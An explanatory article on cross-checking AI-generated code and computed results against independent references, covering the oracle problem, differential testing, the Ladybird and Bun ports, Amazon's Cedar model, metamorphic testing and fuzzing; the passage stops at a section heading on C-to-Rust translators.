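# Cross-checking AI-generated code and computed results against independent references

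## What a cross-check is

Cross-checking tests software by obtaining the same value in two ways and comparing the results. One value comes from the *candidate*, the program or computed figure under test. The other comes from the *reference*, a second source for the same value, such as an older version of the program or a program that somebody else wrote from the same description. A mismatch needs explaining, while a match is evidence that the candidate is right. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how the candidate and the reference were produced. Compiler engineers have used cross-checks for decades, but the method matters more now that language models write a large share of new code faster than people can read it.

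### One invoice, two totals

Suppose a company has a function that adds up the lines of an invoice and rounds the total to whole cents. It has run for years without complaint. A language model writes a replacement, and an engineer runs both functions on the same invoices before switching. For lines of $1.20 and $3.40, both return $4.60. For lines of $1.500 and $1.125 (unit prices can include fractions of a cent), the exact total is $2.625. The old function returns $2.63 and the new one returns $2.62.

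The discrepancy arises because the two functions round $2.625, which lies exactly halfway between two whole-cent amounts, in different ways. The old function rounds halves up, while the new one rounds them to the nearest even digit, as Python's built-in `round` does. The results differ only when the third decimal is a 5 and the digit before it is even. If the final digits of three-decimal totals are evenly spread, this happens for one total in twenty. An engineer who tries three such totals at random has about an 86% chance of seeing no difference. With a hundred totals, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Totals that are already in whole cents never show the difference.

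This small test has the four parts of any cross-check: inputs, two computations, a comparison and a verdict. The inputs are the invoices, and the computations are the old function and the new one. The comparison tests whether the results are equal to the cent. With a *tolerance* of one cent, a difference of up to one cent would count as agreement, so $2.62 and $2.63 would have matched. The verdict is what the engineer concludes from the difference, and she needs more than the two numbers to reach it. Testers call the code that supplies the inputs, runs both computations and compares their outputs a *harness*. They call an input on which the outputs differ a *divergence*.

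### The oracle problem

The engineer could work out the right total for one invoice by hand, without the old function, but she can't do that for a hundred thousand invoices. Cross-checking exists to solve this problem.

A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is correct for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research from 1978 to 2012, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is how to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, preferably without a person looking at each. Barr and colleagues observe that researchers spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically and gave the oracle much less attention. This imbalance matters because a generator can quickly produce a million invoices as test inputs without producing the correct output for any of them.

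A few oracles take almost no work to build. A harness can always report crashes, because a "crash is never the right answer" (McKeeman 1998, *Differential Testing for Software*), but this check would miss $2.62, which looks like a valid total. A harness can also detect changes by saving today's outputs and comparing next month's with them. McKeeman notes that this is useless unless somebody knows that the saved result was correct. A formal specification would determine whether a result is correct, but most programs have none, and those that exist tend to go out of date.

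Sometimes nobody knows the right answer before the program runs. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* concerned programs that people write to find an answer they don't already have. For example, an engineer who writes a simulation to learn how a new bridge will sway in the wind has no table of correct results to check it against, because such a table would have made the simulation unnecessary.

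### A second program in place of the answer

In 1981, Davis and Weyuker proposed a way round this called a *pseudo-oracle*, a second version of the program produced independently, perhaps by another team or in another programming language. In Barr and colleagues' formal version of the rule, a tester runs two different programs *f*₁ and *f*₂ on the same input *x* and accepts the result only if *f*₁(*x*) = *f*₂(*x*). The rule doesn't include the correct answer, so it can be used when nobody knows that answer, but for the same reason it isn't a true oracle.

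When the rule works, it works because a program can be wrong in many ways. Two programmers who make different mistakes will rarely produce the same incorrect ten-digit number, so if both programs print the same number, the most likely explanation is that it is correct. The argument weakens as the range of possible outputs shrinks. If the only possible answers are yes and no, two wrong programs always agree. Agreement on rounding is not much better evidence, because only two whole-cent amounts are plausible for any total.

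Engineers had been doing something similar under other names. *N-version programming*, a technique in fault-tolerant computing, runs several implementations in parallel while the system is in service and chooses an output by vote. *An Effective Test Strategy*, a 1985 Xerox PARC report, describes testing a component by feeding it random sequences of operations and comparing its behaviour with a simulation's. The test bed could repeat any sequence exactly, so the tester could isolate a bug by repeatedly cutting the sequence in half. Its author judged the resulting programs about as bug-free as formal verification would have made them, but this is one engineer's impression of his own work and probably generous. He also says that the test beds took much less time to build than the programs they tested.

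McKeeman's 1998 paper called this practice *differential testing*, the name still used for running two or more comparable programs on the same inputs and treating any difference in output as a possible defect. He worked on compilers, which translate source code into a form that a machine can run, at the computer maker DIGITAL. Several companies sold compilers for the language C, so references were easy to find. His system generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers and ran the compiled programs. If DIGITAL's own compiler crashed or looped forever, the system filed the test. If a competitor's compiler did so, the system discarded the test, because the aim was not to find other companies' bugs. If every run finished but the outputs differed, the system filed the test as a difference for a person to examine.

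For McKeeman, the method's appeal was that it used computer time in place of human effort. Usable compilers agree on nearly everything, so a person needs to look only at the handful of differences among millions of runs. He reports that the system exposed new bugs every day. One compiler treated the condition `if (1.1)` as false, although any non-zero number counts as true in C. Another computed `x != 0 ? x/x : 1` incorrectly. He also acknowledges that developers disliked the method, and he recommends it mainly for software with few known errors, since a team with a long list of customer complaints has little use for more bug reports.

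The technique has since spread well beyond compilers. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes its use at Google, where engineers run the same input through two versions of the same software, as in the invoice example but on a larger scale.

### Four outcomes

On any one input, the outputs agree or they differ, and somebody with access to the truth could say which side was right. The main cases are these:

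| Outputs | Who is right | Invoice example | What the check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Both | $4.60 and $4.60 | Accepts a correct output |
| Agree | Neither | $1.00 and $1.00, where the rule requires $0.99 | Accepts a wrong output |
| Differ | The reference | New $2.62, old $2.63, where the rule is to round halves up | Catches a defect |
| Differ | The candidate | New $2.62, old $2.63, where the rule is to round halves to even | Raises a false alarm |

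A *false alarm* is a divergence that the check reports even though the candidate is correct. A *missed defect* is a wrong candidate that the check accepts, either because the two sides share an error or because they differ only on inputs that nobody tried, such as fractions of a cent when every test invoice is in whole cents.

Barr and colleagues define the same pair formally. They compare real oracles with a "ground truth", an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if it accepts only correct behaviour, so that it never misses a defect, and *complete* if it accepts all correct behaviour, so that it never raises a false alarm. They add that an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

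The two cases of disagreement in the table have identical numbers. Whether each is a caught defect or a false alarm depends on the rounding rule, which is in neither program. The rule may be written in a contract or a tax regulation, or only an accountant may know it. The older function's years of use show only that nobody has complained about a cent, which isn't enough reason to side with it. Most of the bugs McKeeman's system exposed were in the comparison compilers, so a tester who assumed those compilers were correct would have blamed the wrong program for most of the bugs.

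Sometimes people want the old behaviour even if it is wrong. McKeeman mentions the case of a new compiler that replaces an old one and must not upset existing customers. Differential testing then flags every result that differs from the old compiler's, correct or not. The old compiler is a true oracle here because the team is checking that the results match rather than that they are correct.

Two further possibilities don't fit the table neatly. The outputs may differ when both are wrong. The check still catches a defect, but copying the reference's answer won't fix it. The outputs may also differ when both are right. For example, the C standard leaves some constructs *undefined*, meaning that it prescribes no result, so the same program can print different numbers when compiled with two correct compilers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time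 Scaling* that when implementations of one specification disagree, at least one must contain a bug. That is true only if the specification allows exactly one output for the given input, and many specifications allow more than one.

### Errors that both sides share

The $1.00 invoice in the table has three lines of $0.333 each. Suppose the tax rule requires rounding each line before adding. Each line becomes $0.33, and the correct total is $0.99. Both functions add first, get $0.999, and round to $1.00, so they agree on a total that is a cent too high.

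For numerical outputs a line of algebra shows what has happened. Let *t* be the true value, and let the candidate return *t* + *a* and the reference *t* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are their errors. The comparison computes

(*t* + *a*) − (*t* + *b*) = *a* − *b*.

The true value cancels, leaving the difference between the two errors. That difference is zero when both sides are right, but also when both are wrong by the same amount, so a comparison can reveal only errors that the two sides do not share. In the example, *a* and *b* are both one cent. Testing a million more invoices would not expose this mistake, because both functions make it at the same step every time.

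This limits the errors that testing can find, no matter how many inputs are tested. Say the candidate is wrong on 2% of invoices, and on a quarter of those the reference returns the same wrong total. Even if the engineer ran every invoice the company will ever issue, the check would catch errors on at most 1.5% of them, and the other 0.5% would pass the check and go out wrong. Repairing the candidate may not help either. If she edits it until it matches the reference on every invoice she tested, it will also reproduce any errors the reference makes on those invoices.

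Separately written programs can still fail on the same input, which engineers call *common-mode failure*. Both authors may have worked from the same ambiguous sentence in the requirements, or both programs may call the same faulty library.

### When a model writes the code and the tests

Anthropic, which develops Claude, stated in its stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and that Anthropic concedes no third party has verified several of its internal metrics. Anthropic also sells a coding product. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which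 adds that the share across the industry remains unmeasured. Both companies have unusual access to the technology, so their figures probably overstate what is typical.

Reading all of this output is already impractical in places. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce, and it describes human attention as the bottleneck. This is the problem McKeeman described, that human judgement takes a lot of effort, but with far more code to judge. The extra code strengthens the case for his remedy of using machine time instead.

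However, the same model often supplies the checks. According to Infobae, programmers use Claude to write unit tests, which are short programs that run one function and compare its output with an expected value. Claude is also increasingly writing and reviewing code and automating evaluations, according to the summary of Anthropic's filing in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

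A unit test of this kind looks like a cross-check because it compares two values. Suppose the model misreads the tax rule as requiring rounding after adding. It writes a function that returns $1.00 for the three lines of $0.333, and then a test that expects $1.00. The test passes, but both values came from the same misreading, so *a* equals *b* again.

He and colleagues raise a separate objection about the inputs. A language model picks test inputs from patterns in its training text and doesn't execute the program, so its inputs may miss subtle differences between versions. They instead use a *fuzzer*, a tool that runs the code and searches for inputs that reach parts that haven't run yet. That seems an improvement for finding the one total in twenty on which two rounding conventions differ. It doesn't help with the three lines of $0.333, because the fuzzer could supply the right invoice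 and the test would still expect $1.00.

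## Where the reference value comes from

A good reference comes from somewhere other than the model that wrote the candidate. The engineer with the invoices had the old function as her reference. Without it, she could have run a mature accounting package or written a slow, simple version herself. She could also have modelled the tax rule in a formal language, found published worked examples, or asked a colleague to write the function by hand. Other generated programs can also serve as references, but they have their own problems.

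| Reference | Main cost | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The original program, in a port | Keeping the old version running | Bugs that the port copies from it |
| A mature program for the same job | Making inputs and outputs comparable | Misreadings of the standard that both share |
| A slow or high-precision version | Computing time | A wrong formula in both; faults that appear only on large inputs |
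| A formal model | Specialist work, repeated as the code changes | Mistakes in the design; faults in parts that have no model |
| Stored outputs or a conformance suite | Working out each expected value | Faults on any input outside the set |
| A human-written solution | Doing the whole task by hand | Misreadings that its author shares |

### The original program: Ladybird

A *port* is a translation of a program into another programming language. The original program is a convenient reference because it already exists and takes the same inputs. Researchers who build automatic C-to-Rust translators test the Rust output against the original C program. The original isn't a very independent reference, though, because the translator works from it line by line, and a faithful port repeats its mistakes. Teams accept this because a port is supposed to behave the same as the original.

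*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a port of this kind. Andreas Kling, the founder of the Ladybird web browser, moved part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. He directed two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with hundreds of small prompts. The work took about two weeks and produced some 25,000 lines of Rust.

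A JavaScript engine splits a script into tokens, arranges them in a syntax tree, and compiles the tree into *bytecode*, a list of simple instructions that it then executes. Kling ported the steps up to the bytecode and left execution in C++. He required both versions to produce the same tree and the same bytecode, byte for byte. Since the same C++ code executes the bytecode from both versions, identical bytecode should mean identical behaviour, so he did not need to compare what each script did when run.

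This is a stricter test than comparing final results. Two lists of instructions can do the same work but fail a byte-for-byte comparison because they keep intermediate values in different places. To prevent these false alarms, the Rust code assigns storage slots the way the C++ code does. Kling concedes that the result isn't natural Rust, and he plans to simplify it once the team is comfortable retiring the C++ version. Simplifying it may change the bytecode, which would break the exact comparison.

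He used 52,898 tests from test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests as inputs, and reports no regressions on either. A regression is a test that the old version passed and the new one fails, so a script that both versions handle wrongly doesn't count. He also browsed the web with both versions running at once and found identical output for every script they ran. He doesn't say how many scripts there were or mention trying random or deliberately malformed ones. His results are strong evidence that the two versions match on ordinary scripts, but they don't show that either one follows the JavaScript standard. Ladybird (2026) reports in the project's February newsletter that the Rust version is now the default on all platforms.

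### Stored expected outputs: Bun

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, went through a much larger port three months later. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig code in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which develops Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't a neutral source.

Sumner's main reference was Bun's existing test suite, in which each *assertion* compares one actual result with a stored value. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they run unchanged whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On Debian Linux, the suite made 1,386,826 assertions in 60,624 tests. Claude agents repaired the Rust code until every test passed on six platforms, and Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped. Other Claude instances reviewed the new code for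 bugs and departures from the Zig version.

He doesn't describe running the old and new Bun side by side on the same inputs, as Kling did with Ladybird. The port therefore had to match only the behaviour that Bun's developers had written tests for since 2021. Because the agents worked on the code until it passed those tests, a pass is weaker evidence that untested behaviour also matches than it would be if the code had been written without them.

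Sumner counts 19 known regressions from the port, all since fixed, and explains four. In one, a call that updated a list of files sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs such a check in every build, but Rust drops the whole line from the release build. As a result, live page updates broke for some projects, although the debug build worked. In another, the new version crashed on UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes after its opening marker, where the old one had ignored the last byte. In a third, a placeholder value of 64 instead of 2,048 cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272.

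A side-by-side run could have exposed all three, but only if the harness had used the release build, a text file of an awkward length and a project with more than 270,272 file names. It would have been less useful against an off-by-one error that the port copied from the Zig code. That error was discovered only because the placeholder made it reachable, and Rust then stopped the program instead of writing past the end of an array.

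Stored outputs can also cause false alarms. One of Bun's tests expected an error when the program read a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needs less memory per level, so it read the file without an error and failed the test.

The independence of stored outputs depends on who worked them out. People who write a conformance suite derive the expected results from the published standard, so those results don't depend on any particular program. If a team records its own program's outputs instead, the stored values include any errors the program made on those inputs.

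### Mature programs and simple ones

When there is no original, a mature program that does the same job can serve as the reference. McKeeman's tests used rival compilers this way, and engineers have used GCC, a long-established compiler, to check a compiler written by a language model. A mature program is a useful reference because other people wrote it and its users have already run into most of its common bugs. However, it is less independent of generated code than it looks, because its source may have been in the model's training data.

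An engineer can also get a reference value by writing a slower, simpler version of the program. If the original plans delivery routes using a shortcut, the simpler version can try every possible order of stops. That takes only a few lines of code, which leaves little room for mistakes. A computer can check all 3,628,800 orders of ten stops in moments. Twenty stops have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take 77 years to check at a billion a second, so this method would miss a fault that appears only on long routes.

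For numerical work, the simple version may do the same calculation with more digits. Adding 0.1 to zero ten times in ordinary double-precision arithmetic gives 0.9999999999999999, because binary fractions can't represent 0.1 exactly. Decimal arithmetic gives 1. The comparison measures how much error the faster arithmetic introduces, but it won't detect a mistake that both versions share, such as using the wrong formula or adding 0.1 instead of 0.2.

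Some of these simple versions describe large systems. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) cites a small model that Amazon engineers wrote to test ShardStore, a component of the company's S3 storage service. It also cites SibylFS, a model of how file systems should behave that can serve as the reference for many different file systems.

### A formal model: Amazon's Cedar

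Cedar is an open-source language for access rules, such as a rule that interns may not create task lists. An application sends a request to Cedar's engine, which returns Allow or Deny. A wrong Allow is a security hole, so Amazon went further than most teams in building a reference.

The production engine is in Rust. The team also wrote a model of it in Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant*, meaning that it checks every step of a mathematical proof. The core of the decision takes a few lines of Lean, which allow a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, and otherwise deny it. The models of the evaluator, the authorizer and the validator (which checks rules for type errors before anyone uses them) total 1,429 lines, compared with 11,579 lines of Rust for the same components. The Rust code is longer partly because it includes optimisations and helpful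 error messages.

The team then proved properties of the model, for example that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule and that the order of the rules never matters. Being able to prove such properties is the main advantage of a formal model over other references, because the proofs are evidence that the reference itself is right. The proofs take a lot of work to write, running to 5,714 lines, more than three times the length of the models.

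The proofs don't cover the Rust code, so the team checks the code against the model by differential testing. The harness generates random rules, users, resources and requests, runs the model and the Rust code on them, and compares the answers. The model is fast enough for this, with a median of 6 microseconds per authorization test against 10 for the Rust engine. Pant (2026) reports in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that about 100 million tests run each night. According to the developers of Lean, Amazon releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

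Various kinds of random testing had found 21 bugs in Cedar when Disselkoen and colleagues wrote their paper. Ten of these came from comparing the Rust code with the model, and the Rust code wasn't always at fault. In one case the model wrongly rejected `::`, a valid internet address. In another, the model and the Rust code measured the length of a string differently. A flag emoji is one visible character, two Unicode code points or eight bytes, and nobody had decided which of these "length" meant. The team dropped the string length feature because it confused users.

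They also list nine bugs that the testing missed. In three cases the generator was unlikely to produce an input that triggered the bug, in three it didn't produce the right kind of malformed input, and in three the harness never called the faulty part of the program. One of the missed bugs made the validator run forever, but on so few inputs that random testing was very unlikely to reach it. The team found it in the Lean model itself, while trying to prove that the validator always finishes.

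Teams can also connect code to a model through proof or code generation, without running both versions. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proving that Rust code matches a formal specification, which covers every input rather than a sample. A team can instead generate the production code from the verified version. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) reports doing this for an interpreter with 47 instructions, which then passed all 265 tests that a language model wrote for it. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against generating Cedar's code from Lean because engineers would have had to debug machine-written C.

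### Formal models and generated code

Cedar's team wrote its formal model by hand. With generated code, a language model may write the formal model too, so the same misreading could again appear in both the code and the formal model.

Moreira's *Reliable Software in the LLM Era* describes a partial answer. Her company develops Quint, a formal specification language, and used it to change Malachite, a system that lets many computers agree on one result even if some misbehave. A human expert designed the new protocol and described it in English, and AI updated an existing Quint specification to match. People spent their time checking whether particular situations could arise in the specification and whether the protocol failed when it should. In one afternoon they found two small bugs in the English description. AI wrote the production code only after these checks, and a harness replayed scenarios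 from the specification in that code and compared the results.

The specification took about two days and the code a week, where the company would normally have expected the work to take a couple of months. But AI also wrote the harness. If the harness compares too little, the tests can pass even when the code is wrong, and Moreira gives no count of divergences or planted bugs to show how sensitive it was. Her article also promotes her company's product. The main safeguard in this process is the people who examined the specification, since they could catch a misreading before it reached the code.

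A language model might also correct errors in code while translating it. To avoid this, *PastaLean* (2026) translates Python into Lean by fixed rules. If a model turned incorrect Python into correct Lean, a proof about the Lean version would be sound but would not show that the Python people run is correct. The project also uses differential testing to check its translator.

*Specula* (2026) reverses the usual roles by using existing code as the reference for an AI-generated model. AI agents write the model in TLA+, a specification language, and once it matches the code, the system searches it for bugs. It found 62, while two simpler set-ups that didn't ensure a match found 2 and 3. Specula differs from them in other ways as well, so the whole difference can't be attributed to matching, but one example shows why matching helps. A model from one of the simpler set-ups let a message reach a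 client that had already unsubscribed, which the real code prevents, so any bug that depends on such a message is a false alarm.

Even a correct model goes out of date. Quint's developers write that code drifts from its specification as people fix and optimise it, so they recommend replaying the scenarios automatically after each change.

### A solution written by a person

Researchers who test language models sometimes write the reference themselves. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) gave three models from 2025 a university assignment to build a family tree of species from their DNA. One of the researchers wrote a full solution in Python without using any model output, so that it wouldn't contain a model's mistakes. Four of the seven tests compared a generated program's results with this solution.

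Each model tried three times, and none of the nine programs passed the test of similarity scores between species, partly because of the prompt's wording. It specified a score "for each pair of species", and some programs also compared each species with itself, which gives 55 pairs for ten species instead of 45. All nine also failed a test of the distances between branches of the tree, for which the prompt gave no clear method. The reference was based on one reading of an ambiguous task, so a program based on another reading could fail without containing a programming error. Keeping model output out of the reference protects against shared mistakes, but not against a vague task description.

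Using an existing correct solution as the reference is rarely practical outside research. Wang and Zhu (2024) point out in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* that anyone who already had a correct solution wouldn't need to generate one.

### Testing without a reference

*Metamorphic testing* compares two runs of the same program. The tester may not know the right output for any single input, but she knows how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Wang and Zhu give the example of the sine function, for which

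sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*).

To test a program *p* that should compute sines, a tester picks a number *x*, runs *p*(*x*) and *p*(π − *x*), and reports an error if the results differ by more than a small tolerance. The test needs the tolerance because a computer stores π only approximately. For *x* = 0 in double precision, a correct program returns 0 for *p*(0) and about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for *p*(π).

A wrong program can pass this test on every input. Consider

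*f*(*x*) = 4*x*(π − *x*)/π².

Replacing *x* with π − *x* only swaps the two factors, so the relation always holds. The function also matches the sine at 0 and π/2, where it gives 0 and 1. But at π/6 it gives about 0.556, while the sine is 0.5.

If the program's output is sin(*x*) + *e*(*x*), where *e* is its error, then the difference between its outputs at *x* and π − *x* is *e*(*x*) − *e*(π − *x*). The test therefore misses any error that is the same at both points. A second relation, sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), can catch some of these errors. *f* fails it, giving about −0.778 at −π/6 when the relation requires about −0.556. But a program that returns 2 sin(*x*) satisfies both relations and is wrong almost everywhere.

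Finding a relation that is both true and useful takes thought. Wang and Zhu suggest that a navigation app's shortest route should get shorter when the destination moves closer. But a closer destination may be across a river with no bridge, so a correct app could fail that test. Cedar's team found a safer relation for its parser, which had no Lean model. Printing a rule as text and then parsing that text should give back the same rule. The team found six bugs with this check.

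Because most programs have no obvious relation of this kind, Wang and Zhu apply the idea to the prompt. In *metamorphic prompt testing*, they assume that prompts with the same meaning should lead to programs with the same behaviour. A language model rewrites the task description several times, then writes one program from the original and one from each paraphrase. A fuzzer produces up to 20 test inputs. The method flags the original program as wrong if more than half of the paraphrase programs disagree with it on at least one input.

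They tested this with GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, of which GPT-4 got 24 wrong. With five paraphrases, the method caught 18 of the 24 wrong programs and falsely flagged 12 of the 140 correct ones (8.6%). Using seven paraphrases caught no more and raised the false-alarm rate to 11.4%. Wang and Zhu say that rejecting the flagged programs would raise GPT-4's accuracy from 85.4% to 89.0%, but 89.0% is the share of the method's verdicts that were right. The accuracy after rejection would be 95.5%, since 128 of the 134 programs the method accepted were correct.

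The false alarms would matter more with a better model. If only 2% of programs were wrong and the method's rates stayed the same, a thousand programs would include 20 wrong ones. The method would catch 15 of them and raise about 84 false alarms, so a developer would check nearly a hundred reports to find 15 bugs. The method would miss the other five, perhaps because the model misread the task the same way in every paraphrase.

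## Choosing the inputs to compare

Even a perfect reference can reveal an error only if the harness supplies an input on which the candidate goes wrong. Both invoice functions return $4.60 for lines of $1.20 and $3.40, so rerunning that invoice will never show that they round differently. An engineer therefore has to decide how many inputs to try and, more importantly, which ones.

### How many random inputs are enough

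Suppose a defect shows on a fraction *f* of inputs. One random input misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent random inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The chance of missing a common defect falls quickly with more runs. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook, gives the example of a fault that appears in one run out of ten. Five runs all miss it 59% of the time. By the same formula, the figure for 44 runs is less than 1%.

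Detecting rare defects takes far more inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that some AI-written programs passed a screen of 200 random inputs and then failed on roughly 419 of a million (*f* ≈ 0.000419).

| Random inputs (*n*) | Chance that all miss a defect with *f* = 0.000419 | Upper bound on *f* after *n* clean runs (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
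| 200 | 92% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 0.003% |

In practice the engineer doesn't know *f*. She knows only that *n* inputs ran without a divergence, and she wants to know how common a defect could still be. The usual approach is to find the value of *f* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

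*n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on *f* the *rule of three*. After 200 clean inputs, a defect could still affect 1.5% of inputs, 36 times the share affected by the defect in the table.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, says reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to software, because a harness that compares only part of the output can find no mismatch even when an input triggers the defect.

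*STADS* (2018), a statistical treatment of fuzzing, mentions an older alternative, Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, the chance that the next input fails is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.5% after 200 clean runs. This is a best guess, whereas 3/*n* is a cautious limit. The rule assumes that every value of *f* was equally likely before testing began.

Both formulas apply only to inputs from the same source as the ones she tried. If every test invoice has a total in whole cents, *f* is zero for the rounding difference, and ten million clean runs give no evidence about totals that include fractions of a cent. Cedar's generator likewise could not produce the inputs that trigger several of the bugs its random tests missed, so running it for longer would have helped little.

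The 3/*n* bound also requires the inputs to be drawn independently from one distribution. They aren't independent if a tool picks each new input based on what earlier ones did. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024), which derives a related limit on how many random tests are worth running, excludes fuzzers for this reason. A fuzzer may well find more bugs, but the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to its results.

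### Boundary values and fuzzing

Random inputs are easy to produce but rarely include special values such as zero, which can cause a program to divide by zero or skip a loop. A random 32-bit integer is zero about once in 4.3 billion draws, so a million draws have roughly a 0.02% chance of including a zero.

Testers therefore add *boundary values*, inputs at the edges of what a program accepts. For a number, these are zero, one, and the largest and smallest values its type can hold. For a file, they include an empty file and one without a final line break. One weakness of this method is that the number of combinations grows quickly, so ten values for each of six arguments make a million cases. Another is that the tester has to guess where the edges are.

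A *coverage-guided fuzzer* finds some of them by itself. It runs the program on an input and records which branches are executed. If the input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it, makes small random changes to it and runs the program on the changed versions. Suppose a program accepts only files that start with four particular letters, and checks the letters one at a time. Four random bytes match once in 4.3 billion tries on average. A fuzzer keeps the first file with a correct first letter, because that file reaches the check on the second. If it then varies only the next letter each time, it needs about 256 tries per letter, or roughly a thousand in all.

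Coverage helps less when no separate branch leads to the mistake. The invoice functions add and round without branching, so a single invoice runs every line of both. After that, the fuzzer has no new code to reach and finds the rounding difference only by chance.

Fuzzers also produce raw bytes, which are rarely valid inputs. A binary search, for example, needs a sorted list and a number to look for. Somebody usually has to write an *input generator*, a function that turns the bytes into valid inputs, and this work has kept many teams from fuzzing two programs against each other. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses a language model to write the generator. For the binary search, the generator builds a sorted list of distinct integers and picks a target either from the list or from outside it, so that the tests cover both successful and failed searches.

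The model may get the generator wrong, so their tool, DIFUZZI, tests it before use:

1. It checks that the generator compiles and has the expected form.
2. It runs the generator on 100 random strings of bytes to see whether it crashes or hangs.
3. It runs the reference on each resulting input and requires it to finish normally.

If a step fails, the model receives the errors and tries again, and after three failed attempts DIFUZZI drops that reference. Otherwise it joins the reference and the candidate into one program and starts the fuzzer, which searches for inputs that reach new branches in either. Tracking both helps because the candidate may contain a special case that the reference lacks, and a fuzzer that tracked only the reference would not be guided toward it. The search ends after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds. The result is the share of inputs on which both programs behaved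 the same way.

Dristi and Dwyer tried this on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. Half of the candidates were copies of the reference with one small edit, and the other half were separate solutions. DIFUZZI found a difference in every edited copy that behaved differently from the reference and in 92% of the separate solutions that did. Three language models that judged the pairs without running them did almost as well on the edited copies but caught only 51% to 82% of the differing separate solutions. Only 11% of the inputs that one model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, generated to expose the differences in those solutions did so, whereas DIFUZZI reports an input only if the programs' outputs differed when run on it.

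DIFUZZI missed that 8% even though its inputs ran, on average, 96% of the branches in the Python references and 99% in the Java ones. Running a branch once doesn't show that it works for every value. The true miss rate may be higher, since Dristi and Dwyer relied on each benchmark's own tests to decide which pairs differed. The validity check favours inputs that the reference accepts, so the comparison reveals little about how the two programs treat bad input. The binary search generator never repeats a number in its list, although two correct-looking searches are most likely to return different positions when numbers repeat.

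### Searching for inputs that separate two programs

When the candidate is an edited version of the reference, most of the code is unchanged, and a general search wastes much of its effort on it. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) targets the edit instead. It takes a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared codebase, and tries to write tests on which the old and new versions behave differently.

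Reaching the edited lines is often the hard part. The change may be in an internal function that users never call directly. DiffTestGen traces the calls backwards from that function until it finds public functions that lead to it. It gives a language model the change, the surrounding code and instructions for calling those public functions, and asks for 20 tests. The model gets up to five attempts to repair tests that don't run. The tool then runs every test on both versions and measures what Hu and colleagues call *union coverage*:

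(changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) / (all changed lines in both versions).

The measure needs both versions because deleted lines exist only in the old one and added lines only in the new one. If some changed lines haven't run, DiffTestGen picks the test that came closest to them, marks those lines in the code and asks the model for more tests. It stops when all the changed lines have run or a round brings no improvement.

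DiffTestGen exposed a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four Python projects. Hu and colleagues compared it with an earlier tool, Testora, on 439 of them, and also ran Testora with a larger allowance so that writing fewer tests would not put it at a disadvantage. DiffTestGen exposed differences in 350 pull requests with 15,055 tests, while the enlarged version of Testora exposed differences in 277 with 66,948 tests. Most of the gain came from telling the model how to reach the changed code, which alone raised Testora's original total from 251 to 330.

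One change to Keras, a machine-learning library, shows why extra tests didn't help. The change added a single line, which never ran because every test from both versions of Testora failed while loading the relevant module. For such tests *f* is zero, so increasing *n* makes no difference.

People usually edit a program to change what it does, so most differences between versions are deliberate, not bugs. In 70 pull requests, only DiffTestGen found a difference. A language model judged the difference to be unintended in seven of them, and Hu and colleagues confirmed five. This kind of search is better suited to ports, because a port is supposed to keep the program's behavior the same.

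### A re-test of eleven C-to-Rust translators

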